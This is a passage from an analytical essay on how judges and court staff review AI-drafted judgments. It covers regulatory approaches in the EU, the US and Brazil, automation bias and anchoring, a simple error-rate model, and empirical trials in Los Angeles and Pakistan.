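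Enforcement is limited here too. The GDPR applies to courts, but the ordinary data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. The man would probably have to raise the point in an appeal, and to do that he would need to know that a model had drafted the judgment.

### Interim guidance in the United States and binding rules in Brazil

On 31 July 2025, the US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to federal judges and their staff. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to Senator Chuck Grassley as "general, non-technical suggestions" on the use, purchase and security of AI tools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the guidance allows people to use and experiment with AI, and advises them to consider whether to disclose that they did. FedScoop reports that the courts are working on a permanent version.

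Particle News, a news digest, also reports that the guidance calls for verification and warns against delegating core judicial functions. Those points concern examination and final authority, but they are suggestions, so a judge who ignores them breaks no rule.

Two federal judges wrote stricter rules for their own chambers after their staff had used AI in faulty draft orders. As Particle News describes them, Judge Neals bars clerks and interns from using generative AI for research or drafting, and has several levels of review for opinions. Judge Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft. His staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The attachment is evidence that someone found the case, though not that anyone read it. A printed case wouldn't reveal the misread year in the debt claim, but a court could adapt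 the rule by having staff attach the account statement page showing the last payment.

Brazil has binding rules in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees all Brazilian courts except the Supreme Court. The resolution prohibits using generative AI to decide cases autonomously, without the judge's direction, interpretation, verification and review, and leaves the judge fully responsible for the decision. Court software must let the judge change anything that AI generates and review it in detail, along with the data behind it.

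Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge, was in the group that drafted the resolution. Ferrari and colleagues read it as barring judges from even asking a generative system what they should decide. The provisions they cite seem less strict, because a judge who asks for a proposed outcome and then verifies it against the file has not used the tool autonomously. The difference affects ASSIS, a system developed by the Rio de Janeiro state court that drafts decisions from the case file at a judge's request.

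Brazil's rules also address reviewers' skill more fully than their time. The CNJ requires courts to train people before they use these systems, but its chapter on generative AI sets no limit on how many drafts a judge may approve. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average Brazilian judge closes over 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. An eight-hour day would allow about 56 minutes per ruling if the judge did nothing else, but she also has to hold hearings and rule on procedural requests.

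Brazil also goes furthest in checking compliance. When generative AI helps write a decision, the judge may choose whether to mention its use in the text, but the court's internal system must log that use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. For high-risk systems, the CNJ requires courts to record how much human supervision contributed to the results and to submit these records to regular audits. The CNJ also created a national committee that can order audits and change a court's classification of its own tools. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on the committee but no vote. The bar association and the prosecution service can ask the committee to consider an audit if they see signs that a system violates fundamental rights.

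An automatic log can show that a model helped to write the debt judgment, but not whether the judge opened the account statement, unless the court's software records that too. The duty to record human supervision might cover this for high-risk systems, but the resolution doesn't define degrees of supervision or explain how to measure them.

| Instrument | Final authority | Examination | Capacity | Check on compliance |
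|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe guidelines | Judges only; output never binding | Thorough review of all output | Detailed training; no minimum time | Recommended audits of the tools |
| UNESCO guidelines | Human judgment at the centre | "Meaningful" oversight | A response to gaps in training | Left to national and local rules |
| EU AI Act | Power to disregard or override | No express duty for judicial uses | Competence, training, support, awareness of automation bias | Provider's own assessment; national authorities with limited reach |
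| GDPR, Article 22 | Not enough alone, on the logic of *SCHUFA* | Implied, with no set standard | Not specified | Mainly the courts themselves |
| US interim guidance | Reported warning against delegation | Reported call for verification | General suggestions | Voluntary |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Judge may change any output | Verification and review | Training and access to underlying data; no limit on drafts | Automatic logs, audits, national committee |

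### Three judges with the same draft

Suppose three judges receive the same AI draft in another debt claim. This time the last payment was in March 2021, and the draft is correct. Judge Adams reads only the draft, finds it convincing and signs. Judge Baker opens the account statement, compares the payment date with the filing date, finds nothing to correct and signs it unchanged. Judge Clark does not open the file, but she shortens the sentences, replaces some jargon and signs.

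All three judgments are correct, so an appeal court would find no error in them. If the judges were given the original claim, with its misread year, Adams and Clark would give judgment for the company, but Baker would see the true year and refuse judgment. Baker's review was the only substantive one, even in the claim where all three judges reached the correct result.

All three would satisfy a rule that requires only final authority, because each could have rejected the draft. The Los Angeles pilot requires judges to review and edit each draft. Clark can point to her edits, but Baker had nothing to correct and would break the rule if the court took "edit" literally.

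The CEPEJ guidelines distinguish the judges more clearly. Adams could claim that she reviewed the output thoroughly, since she read every word, but she and Clark both left the assessment of the evidence to the model. Baker would also fare better under Brazil's duty to verify. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the three might not differ. If the tool warns users about automation bias and links each date to its source, the provider may have met its obligations in every case. Whether the court has complied depends on whom it assigned and how it trained and supported them, and all three judges may have taken the same training course.

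An auditor who counted edits would rank Clark first and count zero for both Adams and Baker. A record of which documents each judge opened would distinguish Baker from Adams, at least until judges learned that auditors were counting opened files and began to open them without reading. A note of the decisive date, which the judge writes before seeing the draft, would be harder to fake. But detailed records would let court administrators watch how each judge works, which could threaten her independence.

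A court could instead plant known errors in practice files and see which judges find them. This might show, for example, that one judge checks dates and another doesn't. But judges who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would with a full caseload.

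## Why reviewers accept errors in a draft

People approve wrong answers from machines for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A judge may miss the wrong year in the debt claim by never opening the file or by misreading the account statement. A rule that makes judges open the statement doesn't stop them from misreading it.

### Automation bias

The draft in the debt claim gives the date of the last payment and links to the account statement. If the judge accepts the date without opening the link, that is automation bias. It is also over-reliance if the year is wrong and she would have found the right one on her own.

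The effect predates AI drafting and, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, is well documented in fields such as aviation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of electronic prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient.

Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it. If few prisoners reoffend, a group in which 18% do may still be riskier than the rest, and an official could reasonably leave the rating alone. Disagreeing also takes more work, because another person must validate any change to a rating. A court would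 create the same pressure if judges needed a supervisor's approval only when they departed from a draft.

American judges seem much more willing to disagree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The review found that judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But it found little evidence on when an override makes the decision better or worse, so frequent overrides don't show that judges catch the scores' errors.

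It is also unclear how far this applies to drafts. A judge who receives a risk score may have information that the software lacks, such as whether the defendant shows remorse. In an undefended debt claim, the defendant is not in front of the judge, who has the same documents as the software, so she has to find any reason to disagree with the draft in those documents.

A reviewer may also check a draft less carefully when it fits their prejudices. In an experiment by Green and Chen that Agudo and colleagues describe, people followed an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk for Black defendants or a low risk for white ones. Similarly, a judge who assumes that people who ignore a claim usually owe the money may not question a draft that gives judgment for the company.

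A reviewer also cannot judge from a draft's tone when to check it, because a language model can write a wrong date as confidently as a right one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles but missed recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%.

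### Anchoring

Suppose the judge does open the statement. The scan is blurred, and the last digit of the year could be a 0 or a 1. Because she has just read "2021" in the draft, she sees a 1. This is anchoring, and it differs from automation bias because she checked and still got the wrong answer.

Agudo and colleagues studied the effect with 150 laypeople in Spain, who each judged three criminal cases online. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment before seeing the rating and confirming or changing it.

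In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of participants who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. When participants could confirm or change the rating, only 25 of the 150 kept it, while 58 chose the answer that the testimony supported and 67 chose "medium". More than half of those who rejected the AI's rating therefore moved only part of the way towards the right answer. Anchoring would produce this pattern, although some participants may have chosen "medium" because the contradiction left them unsure.

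A judge can compromise on an amount, but not on whether a payment happened in 2020 or 2021. If a draft awards $4,800 and the documents support only $3,000, a judge who senses that the figure is too high might settle on $4,200.

Making a judgment before seeing the wrong rating gave only limited protection against it. Of the 74 participants who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer. The group that judged first was still right slightly more often than the group that saw the rating first (43.2% against 34.2%), but the difference could be due to chance.

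The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, clearer testimony and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants gave their own ratings of the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100. Where the testimony pointed to innocence, the average was 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's wrong rating and 18.1 among people who had not. Where the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. The wrong rating shifted judgments by about ten points without reversing the typical verdict. But when participants confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each group were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

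The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, although Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. The AI also gave only a label, without reasons. Reasons could make a draft judgment more persuasive, but they could also give a careful reader more to check.

### Omissions

Anchoring and automation bias both concern what the draft contains, but the draft also leaves out the letter in which the man said he stopped paying in early 2020. The judge could check every sentence against its source, find each one accurate, and never learn that the letter exists.

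Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the draft, from errors of omission, which leave no trace in it. A reviewer can catch an invented precedent by checking a legal database. Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, argues that the only way to find a missing precedent or fact is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. In his view, reviewing the output therefore cannot be enough, even in principle.

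That argument is too strong for omissions of law, though it holds much better for omissions of fact. Williams himself cites a New York judge who complained that AI-generated filings ignored controlling appeal court decisions. The judge could notice this because he or she already knew which decisions should be there. A judge who handles debt claims every week would also notice if a draft never mentioned the four-year limit. But her knowledge of the law would not help her notice that the draft had left out a letter in one man's file.

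The form of assistance may matter here. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made them neither faster nor better. Someone reading a highlighted file still has the whole document and may come across the letter, which she would not see in a summary if the model left it out.

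### Rare errors

A reviewer's attention can also fall because the tool is usually right. Suppose one draft in 100 is wrong and each check takes four minutes. Even a reviewer who catches every error will spend nearly seven hours checking, on average, for each one she finds. After 200 correct drafts, she may stop opening the statement because it has never changed the result, and then miss a draft that gets the year wrong.

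A survey of 380 law students in India weakly supports the idea that encountering errors keeps people alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports that students who said they had encountered fabricated citations also said they checked AI output more often. However, these are self-reports, and the students may have found more fabrications because they checked more often.

In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, the AI was wrong in one case out of three, so participants met errors far more often than they would with a tool a court would want to use. If attention falls as errors become rarer, people reviewing a good tool may catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

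### A simple model of review

A short formula shows how these failures affect the judgments that a court issues. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *s* the share of correct drafts that she spoils by changing them to something wrong. Then:

**final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s**

The first part counts wrong drafts that get through, and the second counts correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong (*e* = 10%), a careful reviewer might catch 60 of them (*c* = 60%) and spoil 18 of the 900 correct ones (*s* = 2%), leaving 40 + 18 = 58 wrong judgments, or 5.8%. A hurried reviewer might catch only 20 (*c* = 20%) and, because she changes less, spoil only nine (*s* = 1%), leaving 80 + 9 = 89 wrong judgments, or 8.9%.

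Suppose that judges working without AI get 8% of these cases wrong. With the tool, the careful reviewer does better than that, but the hurried reviewer does worse, even though she improves on the drafts, which had an error rate of 10%. A court that only compared drafts with final judgments would see her correcting errors and conclude that the system worked. It would have to compare her results with unaided decisions to discover that parties were better off before. Since she rarely spoils a correct draft, she would need to catch about 29% of the wrong ones to match the unaided judges.

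A more accurate drafting tool doesn't always lead to fewer errors in the final decisions. Suppose the supplier halves the tool's error rate to 5%, and the careful reviewer, who now meets fewer errors, catches 20% of them instead of 60%. If she still spoils 2% of the correct drafts, the final error rate is 5.9%, slightly higher than before the improvement. If the tool errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who spoils 2% of correct drafts adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every one of the tool's. In practice she would probably learn to make fewer changes, but then she might also catch fewer errors.

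*c* alone doesn't show which errors survive. Of the 100 wrong drafts, suppose 60 contain a visible error and 40 leave something out. A reviewer who catches 90% of the visible errors and 15% of the omissions catches 54 + 6 = 60 drafts, so *c* is still 60%. But 34 of the 40 drafts she misses leave something out. A test that used only invented citations and wrong dates would measure her catch rate as 90%.

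All of these numbers are invented, and courts rarely know the real ones. Williams writes that research on legal AI has measured how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. One partial exception is the work of Worledge and colleagues, who analyse over-reliance in their trial of a tool for the Los Angeles court. Even the unaided error rate depends on what counts as an error. Besides the 4% of default judgments that should never have been granted, their audit found that 10% were for too much money and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to amend before judgment.

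The formula also treats all errors alike. Wrongly refusing judgment to a debt buyer, which may be able to correct its papers and try again, counts the same as wrongly allowing it to take money from a defendant's wages. If most of a tool's errors favour claimants, fewer errors overall could still leave defendants worse off. The formula doesn't measure how long a review takes, whether the judge can explain the result, or whether the parties got a hearing. It also assumes that someone can tell whether an answer is correct, which is easy for a payment date but much harder for which parent a child should live with.

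### Green's case against relying on oversight

Rules that require human review assume that the reviewer catches enough errors to make the tool acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, attacks that assumption. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and he argues as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
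2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use algorithms that would be too faulty or controversial to use alone.
4. They therefore create a false sense of security, and they let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to be in control.

One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. The court attached warnings about the scores' limits and relied on judges to use their own discretion. If judges can't use those warnings to identify a wrong score, relying on their discretion only makes the practice look safer.

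Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and to support any promised human oversight with empirical evidence. The public should then be able to review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. In terms of the model, a court would have to estimate *e*, *c* and *s* before using the tool, whereas at present it can assume that review works.

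The best reply is that Green's second step depends on how a particular system works and on what a court would do without it. Green accepts that better design can improve oversight. A reviewer who must search a 55-page file may miss an error that they would catch if the account statement appeared beside the draft. Courts also make mistakes without AI, as the Los Angeles audit shows, and law students in the trial by Worledge and colleagues were more accurate with the tool than without it. A system whose reviewers miss many errors could still be better than the one it replaces. On this view, a court that waited for near-perfect oversight would leave debt defendants with the four-minute check they get now.

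This reply weakens the claim that people can't oversee these tools, but it supports Green's demand for evidence, because a trial comparing aided with unaided review is the kind of evidence he wants. What a court may do before it has such results remains in dispute. Williams shows that New York's court rules and bar association reports repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and prescribe training, checklists and human review instead. Some of the work falls on people poorly placed to do it, such as legal aid programmes told to track their own error rates. These steps may be useful, but none of them measures how many wrong drafts a court's judges sign.

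The democratic part of Green's proposal is harder to apply to courts than to government agencies. If politicians decided which drafting tools judges could use, they might gain influence over how judges decide cases against the government. To avoid this, a judicial council could approve the tools after publishing its evidence and inviting comments, though that would give the public less control than Green wants.

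### Remedies and what they target

Making judges decide before they read the draft is meant to prevent anchoring, and it also forces them to open the file. Tests of this approach have had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that favour it. In one, participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who made estimates both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In the other, participants had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal, and those who chose before seeing wrong advice from an AI did better and followed the advice less often. But in Agudo and colleagues' own experiments, most of the benefit disappeared once participants saw a wrong rating.

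Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else examine any disagreement. In the debt claim, the judge would note that the last payment was in March 2020 and the tool would report March 2021. A second judge would then check the statement, so the first would not have to defend her answer against the tool's. The researchers based this proposal on their results but did not test it. It would catch an error that only the judge or only the tool made, but if both misread the blurred digit as a 1, nobody would look again.

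Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may also do worse when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of participants who had seen the AI's correct ratings for two cases judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The difference disappeared in the second experiment, which had clearer testimony and a finer scale, so seeing a correct answer first may help only when the evidence is harder to interpret.

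A second reader can catch errors that the first misses through tiredness or haste. The model can estimate the benefit by treating the first reader's judgments as the second reader's drafts. Adding a second reviewer who works independently would reduce the error rate from 5.8% to 4.2% if both reviewers are careful, and from 8.9% to 8.0% if both are hurried. One judge working without AI also has an error rate of 8.0%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a second reader who sees that a colleague has approved the draft has another reason to accept it.

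Independent readers also disagree more than one might expect. Worledge and colleagues had trained law students check the Los Angeles files, and pairs of students agreed only 88% of the time on whether a case met the requirements on the last payment date and the time limit. The researchers got three independent opinions on each case and took the majority view. A court could hardly get three opinions on every claim, but it could do so for a random sample to learn how often its usual review fails.

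A court can also help a reviewer stay attentive by planting errors in her ordinary work, not just in practice files, so that she encounters errors often enough to keep looking for them. If she knows that the court does this but can't tell which drafts it has altered, she has to treat every draft as a possible test. The court can also estimate the share of errors she catches. If she finds 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The planted errors must include omissions, or the estimate will be too high. The software must also prevent an altered draft from becoming a real judgment if the reviewer misses the error.

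Warning reviewers about AI error takes less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which people without medical training did a simulated medical task with AI recommendations. A warning about AI error reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. The researchers found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the AI gave false alarms or missed real cases, though they note that doctors would weigh those two errors differently. The results give some support to the EU AI Act's approach of making reviewers aware of automation bias. They don't show that a warning still works on a judge who has seen it beside thousands of drafts, and a general warning wouldn't show her that a particular file contains a letter.

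A minimum review time is meant to stop people from accepting a draft unchecked because they are in a hurry, though a timer can show only that the file stayed open. The Los Angeles figures give an idea of the staff time needed for longer reviews. The law students spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys spend about four. The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff for review, which takes about 2,000 hours at the attorneys' pace and would take about 7,050 at the students'. The students were applying detailed research guidelines, so a court might need less time than they did.

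Limiting the types of case in which AI drafts decisions reduces the number of wrong drafts that reach reviewers. CEPEJ already recommends using AI less where more is at stake. A court could also exclude cases in which reviewers are likely to miss an error or the tool is likely to make one, such as those where the decisive document is a poor scan or the law has recently changed. Courts can restrict the tools as well. According to Williams, the New York courts' interim policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations and analysis. However, when these courts approve a product, they confirm only that it is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task.

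Omissions are the hardest errors to design against. A court can make some of them visible by requiring the draft to address a fixed list of points, each with a page reference. If the tool finds no evidence of the last payment, the reviewer sees a blank where the reference should be. This works for requirements that every debt claim shares. But no one drawing up the list could have known that this man would write to the court about losing his job, so someone still has to look through the file for documents that the draft doesn't mention.

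## What trials with judges and court reviewers found

Participants in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues had no legal training and judged cases written for the research. Other researchers have tested AI assistance in settings closer to real court work, with law students reviewing real debt files from Los Angeles and with serving trial judges in Pakistan.

### The audit in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had reviewed without AI, all from claims that debt buyers filed in 2023 and 2024. The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments, reduced 10%, and required an amendment first in 32%, for instance because no sworn evidence supported the balance or the debtor's address.

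The 4% figure is based on seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. With up to 30,000 requests a year, a 4% rate would mean up to about 1,200 judgments the court should have refused.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how many serious defects the court's staff catch now. The researchers had picked some of the cases because a company had requested a default judgment, regardless of what the court then decided. Six of these 92 cases had defects that called for refusal, but the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds that the researchers checked. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true catch rate could be as high as about 40%. Even at that rate, the review that an AI tool would replace misses more than half of the serious defects.

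### The trial of an assistant for reviewers

The researchers then built a tool, the Default Assistant, that checks a file against seven requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the supporting passages. The trial therefore tested how people review a list of recommendations, not a finished draft judgment.

The 66 participants were law students. They had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with one of the court's research attorneys, and then each reviewed 12 cases. The researchers randomly chose which participants had the tool. Both groups used the same on-screen checklist and had at most ten minutes per case, after which the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

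With the tool, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds. For a case with seven requirements, that cuts the time from just under six minutes to just over four. The court's attorneys already spend about four minutes per case, so a court that adopted the tool might gain accuracy without saving time.

The gains differed between requirements. The table covers 204 case reviews in each group, and its counts of defects caught are calculated from the rates Worledge and colleagues published.

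| Requirement | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Defects caught without tool | Defects caught with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
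| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | No defects | No defects |
| Request no higher than the complaint | 90% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The accuracy figures combine missed defects with false alarms. On the payment date, students without the tool missed three defects and raised 42 false alarms, while students with the tool missed one defect and raised 23 false alarms. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from rejecting fewer sound claims. That saves the court and the companies trouble, but it does little for a defendant whom a company sued too late. He would have been fairly safe with either group, since the students without the tool caught 29 of 32 defects when they had a checklist and up to ten minutes.

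The tool did not help students catch more defects in the debtor's address or in the record of ownership. A wrong address matters in a default case because it may explain why the defendant never answered. Students with the tool did catch many more requests for too much money, but the researchers warn that this difference and several others come from one or two cases, probably because more than one student reviewed the same file. In cases where the court should have refused judgment altogether, students with the tool rejected 9 of 11 and those without it rejected 8.

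To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted cases where a student with the tool accepted its mistake and a student without it got the requirement right. There were only a few such cases for any one requirement, but they occurred across the requirements. Overall, the students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more by following its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

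Their review still added little to the tool's accuracy. On the payment date, the tool alone was right 87% of the time (*e* = 13% in the earlier model), and students using it were right 88% of the time. The students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool on five other requirements and two points less accurate on the amount requested. None of these differences is statistically reliable. If the students caught more than half of the tool's mistakes on the payment date, as they did overall, they must also have overturned at least ten correct recommendations.

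The effects in a working court could be larger or smaller. Court staff have often handled hundreds of these cases, while the students were new to them. The students also had more time, and a checklist, which may itself improve accuracy. With four minutes per case, reviewers without the tool would probably miss more, which would make the tool look better. But reviewers with the tool would have less time to open the links and might accept more of its mistakes. The study lasted four hours, too short to show whether people check less after months of mostly correct recommendations.

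The trial also counted only errors on its seven requirements, so if a student had overlooked something like the man's letter to the court, that would not have counted as an error.

### The trial in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a much larger trial with judges in office. With Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments before it answers. (The article by Ferrari and colleagues has the same name.) Judges could use it for research, summaries, translation and drafting. About half of the country's trial judges volunteered, 1,559 in all, and the researchers divided them into three groups:

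- 1,197 judges received the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work.
- 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

The targeted training was six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks. In the assignments, judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and checked the chatbot's answers against sources. Assignment to the chatbot with targeted training led to an average of about 212 prompts per judge, compared with about 25 for the chatbot with the general course. If a court buys a tool but offers only general instruction, its judges may hardly use it.

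The researchers also classified what judges asked for. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges wanted information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the legal conclusion and asked the chatbot to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges delegated substantive work by asking the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. The judges sent about 270,000 prompts in total, so a fifth would be more than 50,000.

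Targeted training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, which the instructors had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. Trained judges also seemed more inclined to decide first and then have the chatbot carry out the decision. But a log of requests can't show whether a judge checked an answer before using it.

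Two features of the design complicate comparisons between the groups. In a later survey, 55% of the judges without the chatbot said they often used generative AI anyway. The groups also came from two separate draws. According to the analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges registered first, and the researchers randomly chose 487 to start at once and 492 to start in September 2024. All 979 eventually received the chatbot and the training. Another 580 judges registered later, and the two smaller groups came entirely from these. The early volunteers rated their own research skills higher, at about 6.7 out of 10 against 6.2. Mehmood and colleagues compared each wave of trained judges separately with the smaller groups and got broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that this difference explains the findings.

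### How the researchers estimated the effect on case numbers

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers couldn't directly compare trained judges with untrained ones. Instead, they calculated each district's exposure, the share of its sitting judges who received the chatbot and training in the first wave, in March 2024. They then tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts with higher exposure.

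To illustrate the method, suppose two hypothetical districts, A and B, each resolved 29,000 cases a year through 2023. In 2024, a fifth of the judges in District A have the chatbot and training, and none in District B do. District A resolves 31,500 cases that year and District B resolves 29,700. The method treats District B's increase of 700 as the effect of changes across the country, such as a new procedural rule. District A's increase of 2,500 is 1,800 larger than District B's, and the method attributes those 1,800 cases to the chatbot and training. Lasting differences between the districts, such as size, don't affect the result because the method compares each district with its own past.

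The median district had about 20% of its judges in the first wave. At that level, the researchers estimate 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200. They doubt that trained judges simply worked harder, because those judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

The method assumes that, without the chatbot, districts with high and low exposure would have changed in the same way. The random draw partly supports this assumption because it determined which early volunteers started in March, but it did not determine how many judges volunteered in each district. Districts with many volunteers would tend to have higher exposure, and they might have been speeding up anyway. The researchers found only small differences in trend before 2024, which is somewhat reassuring.

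The effect is also surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of the judges normally resolved a fifth of the cases, or about 5,840, then 1,848 more means that each of them resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet trained judges sent only about five prompts a week on average. Part of the increase may come from the judges who started in September, before the year-end count. Districts with many volunteers probably had more of these judges too, and the exposure measure doesn't count them. Figures for individual judges would help settle the question, but until someone publishes them, the finding that courts resolved more cases is more certain than the estimate of how many more.

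### Why appeals and writing quality reveal little about undetected errors

To check whether courts were resolving more cases by making more mistakes, Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to other judges within the same trial courts. In a district with 20% exposure, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This fall of less than 1% is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so it is safer to conclude that appeals did not clearly rise. The researchers could not yet count reversals by higher courts, which may take several years.

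The appeal rate measures how often losing parties object. The man in the debt claim would not know there was anything to object to. Other people notice an error but can't afford a lawyer or miss the deadline. Some people appeal against correct judgments because they dislike the result.

A rise in errors could therefore have little effect on the number of appeals. Suppose the chatbot led to ten more wrong judgments in every 1,000 cases that trained judges decided, and these judges decided a fifth of a district's cases. The district would have two more wrong judgments per 1,000 cases. If one in 20 of the losing parties appealed, appeals would rise by 0.1 per 1,000 cases, which is less than the fall the researchers measured. Appeals could even fall while errors rose if a fluent AI draft persuaded more losing parties that the judge was right.

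The second check was on the quality of the judges' writing. The judges submitted about 4,000 of their own opinions as part of their courses. A language model compared the clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for judges without the chatbot, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. There was also no clear change in readability, length, or slanted language about gender and religion.

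Two Pakistani lawyers made some of the same comparisons without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But comparing two opinions doesn't show whether either one matches its case file. A judgment that gives the last payment as March 2021 and correctly applies the four-year limit is clear and well reasoned, and only the account statement shows that the date is wrong. A tool that improves the prose could therefore raise the quality score without making any decision more accurate.

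### Summaries and highlighting

A US experiment suggests that the form of AI assistance matters as well as its accuracy. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked each of the 206 law students mentioned earlier to read three legal complaints, answer factual questions about them and judge whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly assigned students to see a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

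Highlighting alone cut the average time by about six minutes, from just over 22 minutes to just under 16. Students given both forms of help took longer than those given only highlighting. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. Neither form of help changed how students rated the plaintiffs' cases or whether they scrolled to the end of the document.

It is not clear why highlighting worked. As a by-product of writing the summary, the software shaded the words that had most influenced the model. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers were shaded, so the highlighting did not simply point them to the answers.

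The experiment didn't test how well people catch a bad summary, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready to publish. Of 100 randomly chosen complaints, 58 met that standard. The students also had the whole complaint beside the summary and as much time as they wanted. A judge with a long file and little time might read only the summary, which the students had no reason to do.

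Nielsen and colleagues also caution that law students and judges have behaved differently in earlier experiments on deciding cases. They suggest the difference may be smaller when the task is to find facts in a document, because ideology has less room to affect the answer. If so, student results may better predict how clerks check a payment date than how judges decide a disputed case.

### Risk scores compared with full drafts

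Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had little effect on judges' decisions, based partly on the first randomised field trial of such scores, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. That doesn't show much influence, because a judge may reach the same decision without a score, and the rates of wrong predictions about reoffending were about the same with and without the recommendations. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing faded over time.

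Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this research does not point to over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. But their review was not systematic, relied mostly on American studies and left out AI that generates documents. There are also exceptions, such as Travis County, Texas, where a study described by Nielsen and colleagues found that introducing scores led judges to set cash bail less often and detain fewer people before trial, as the county had intended.

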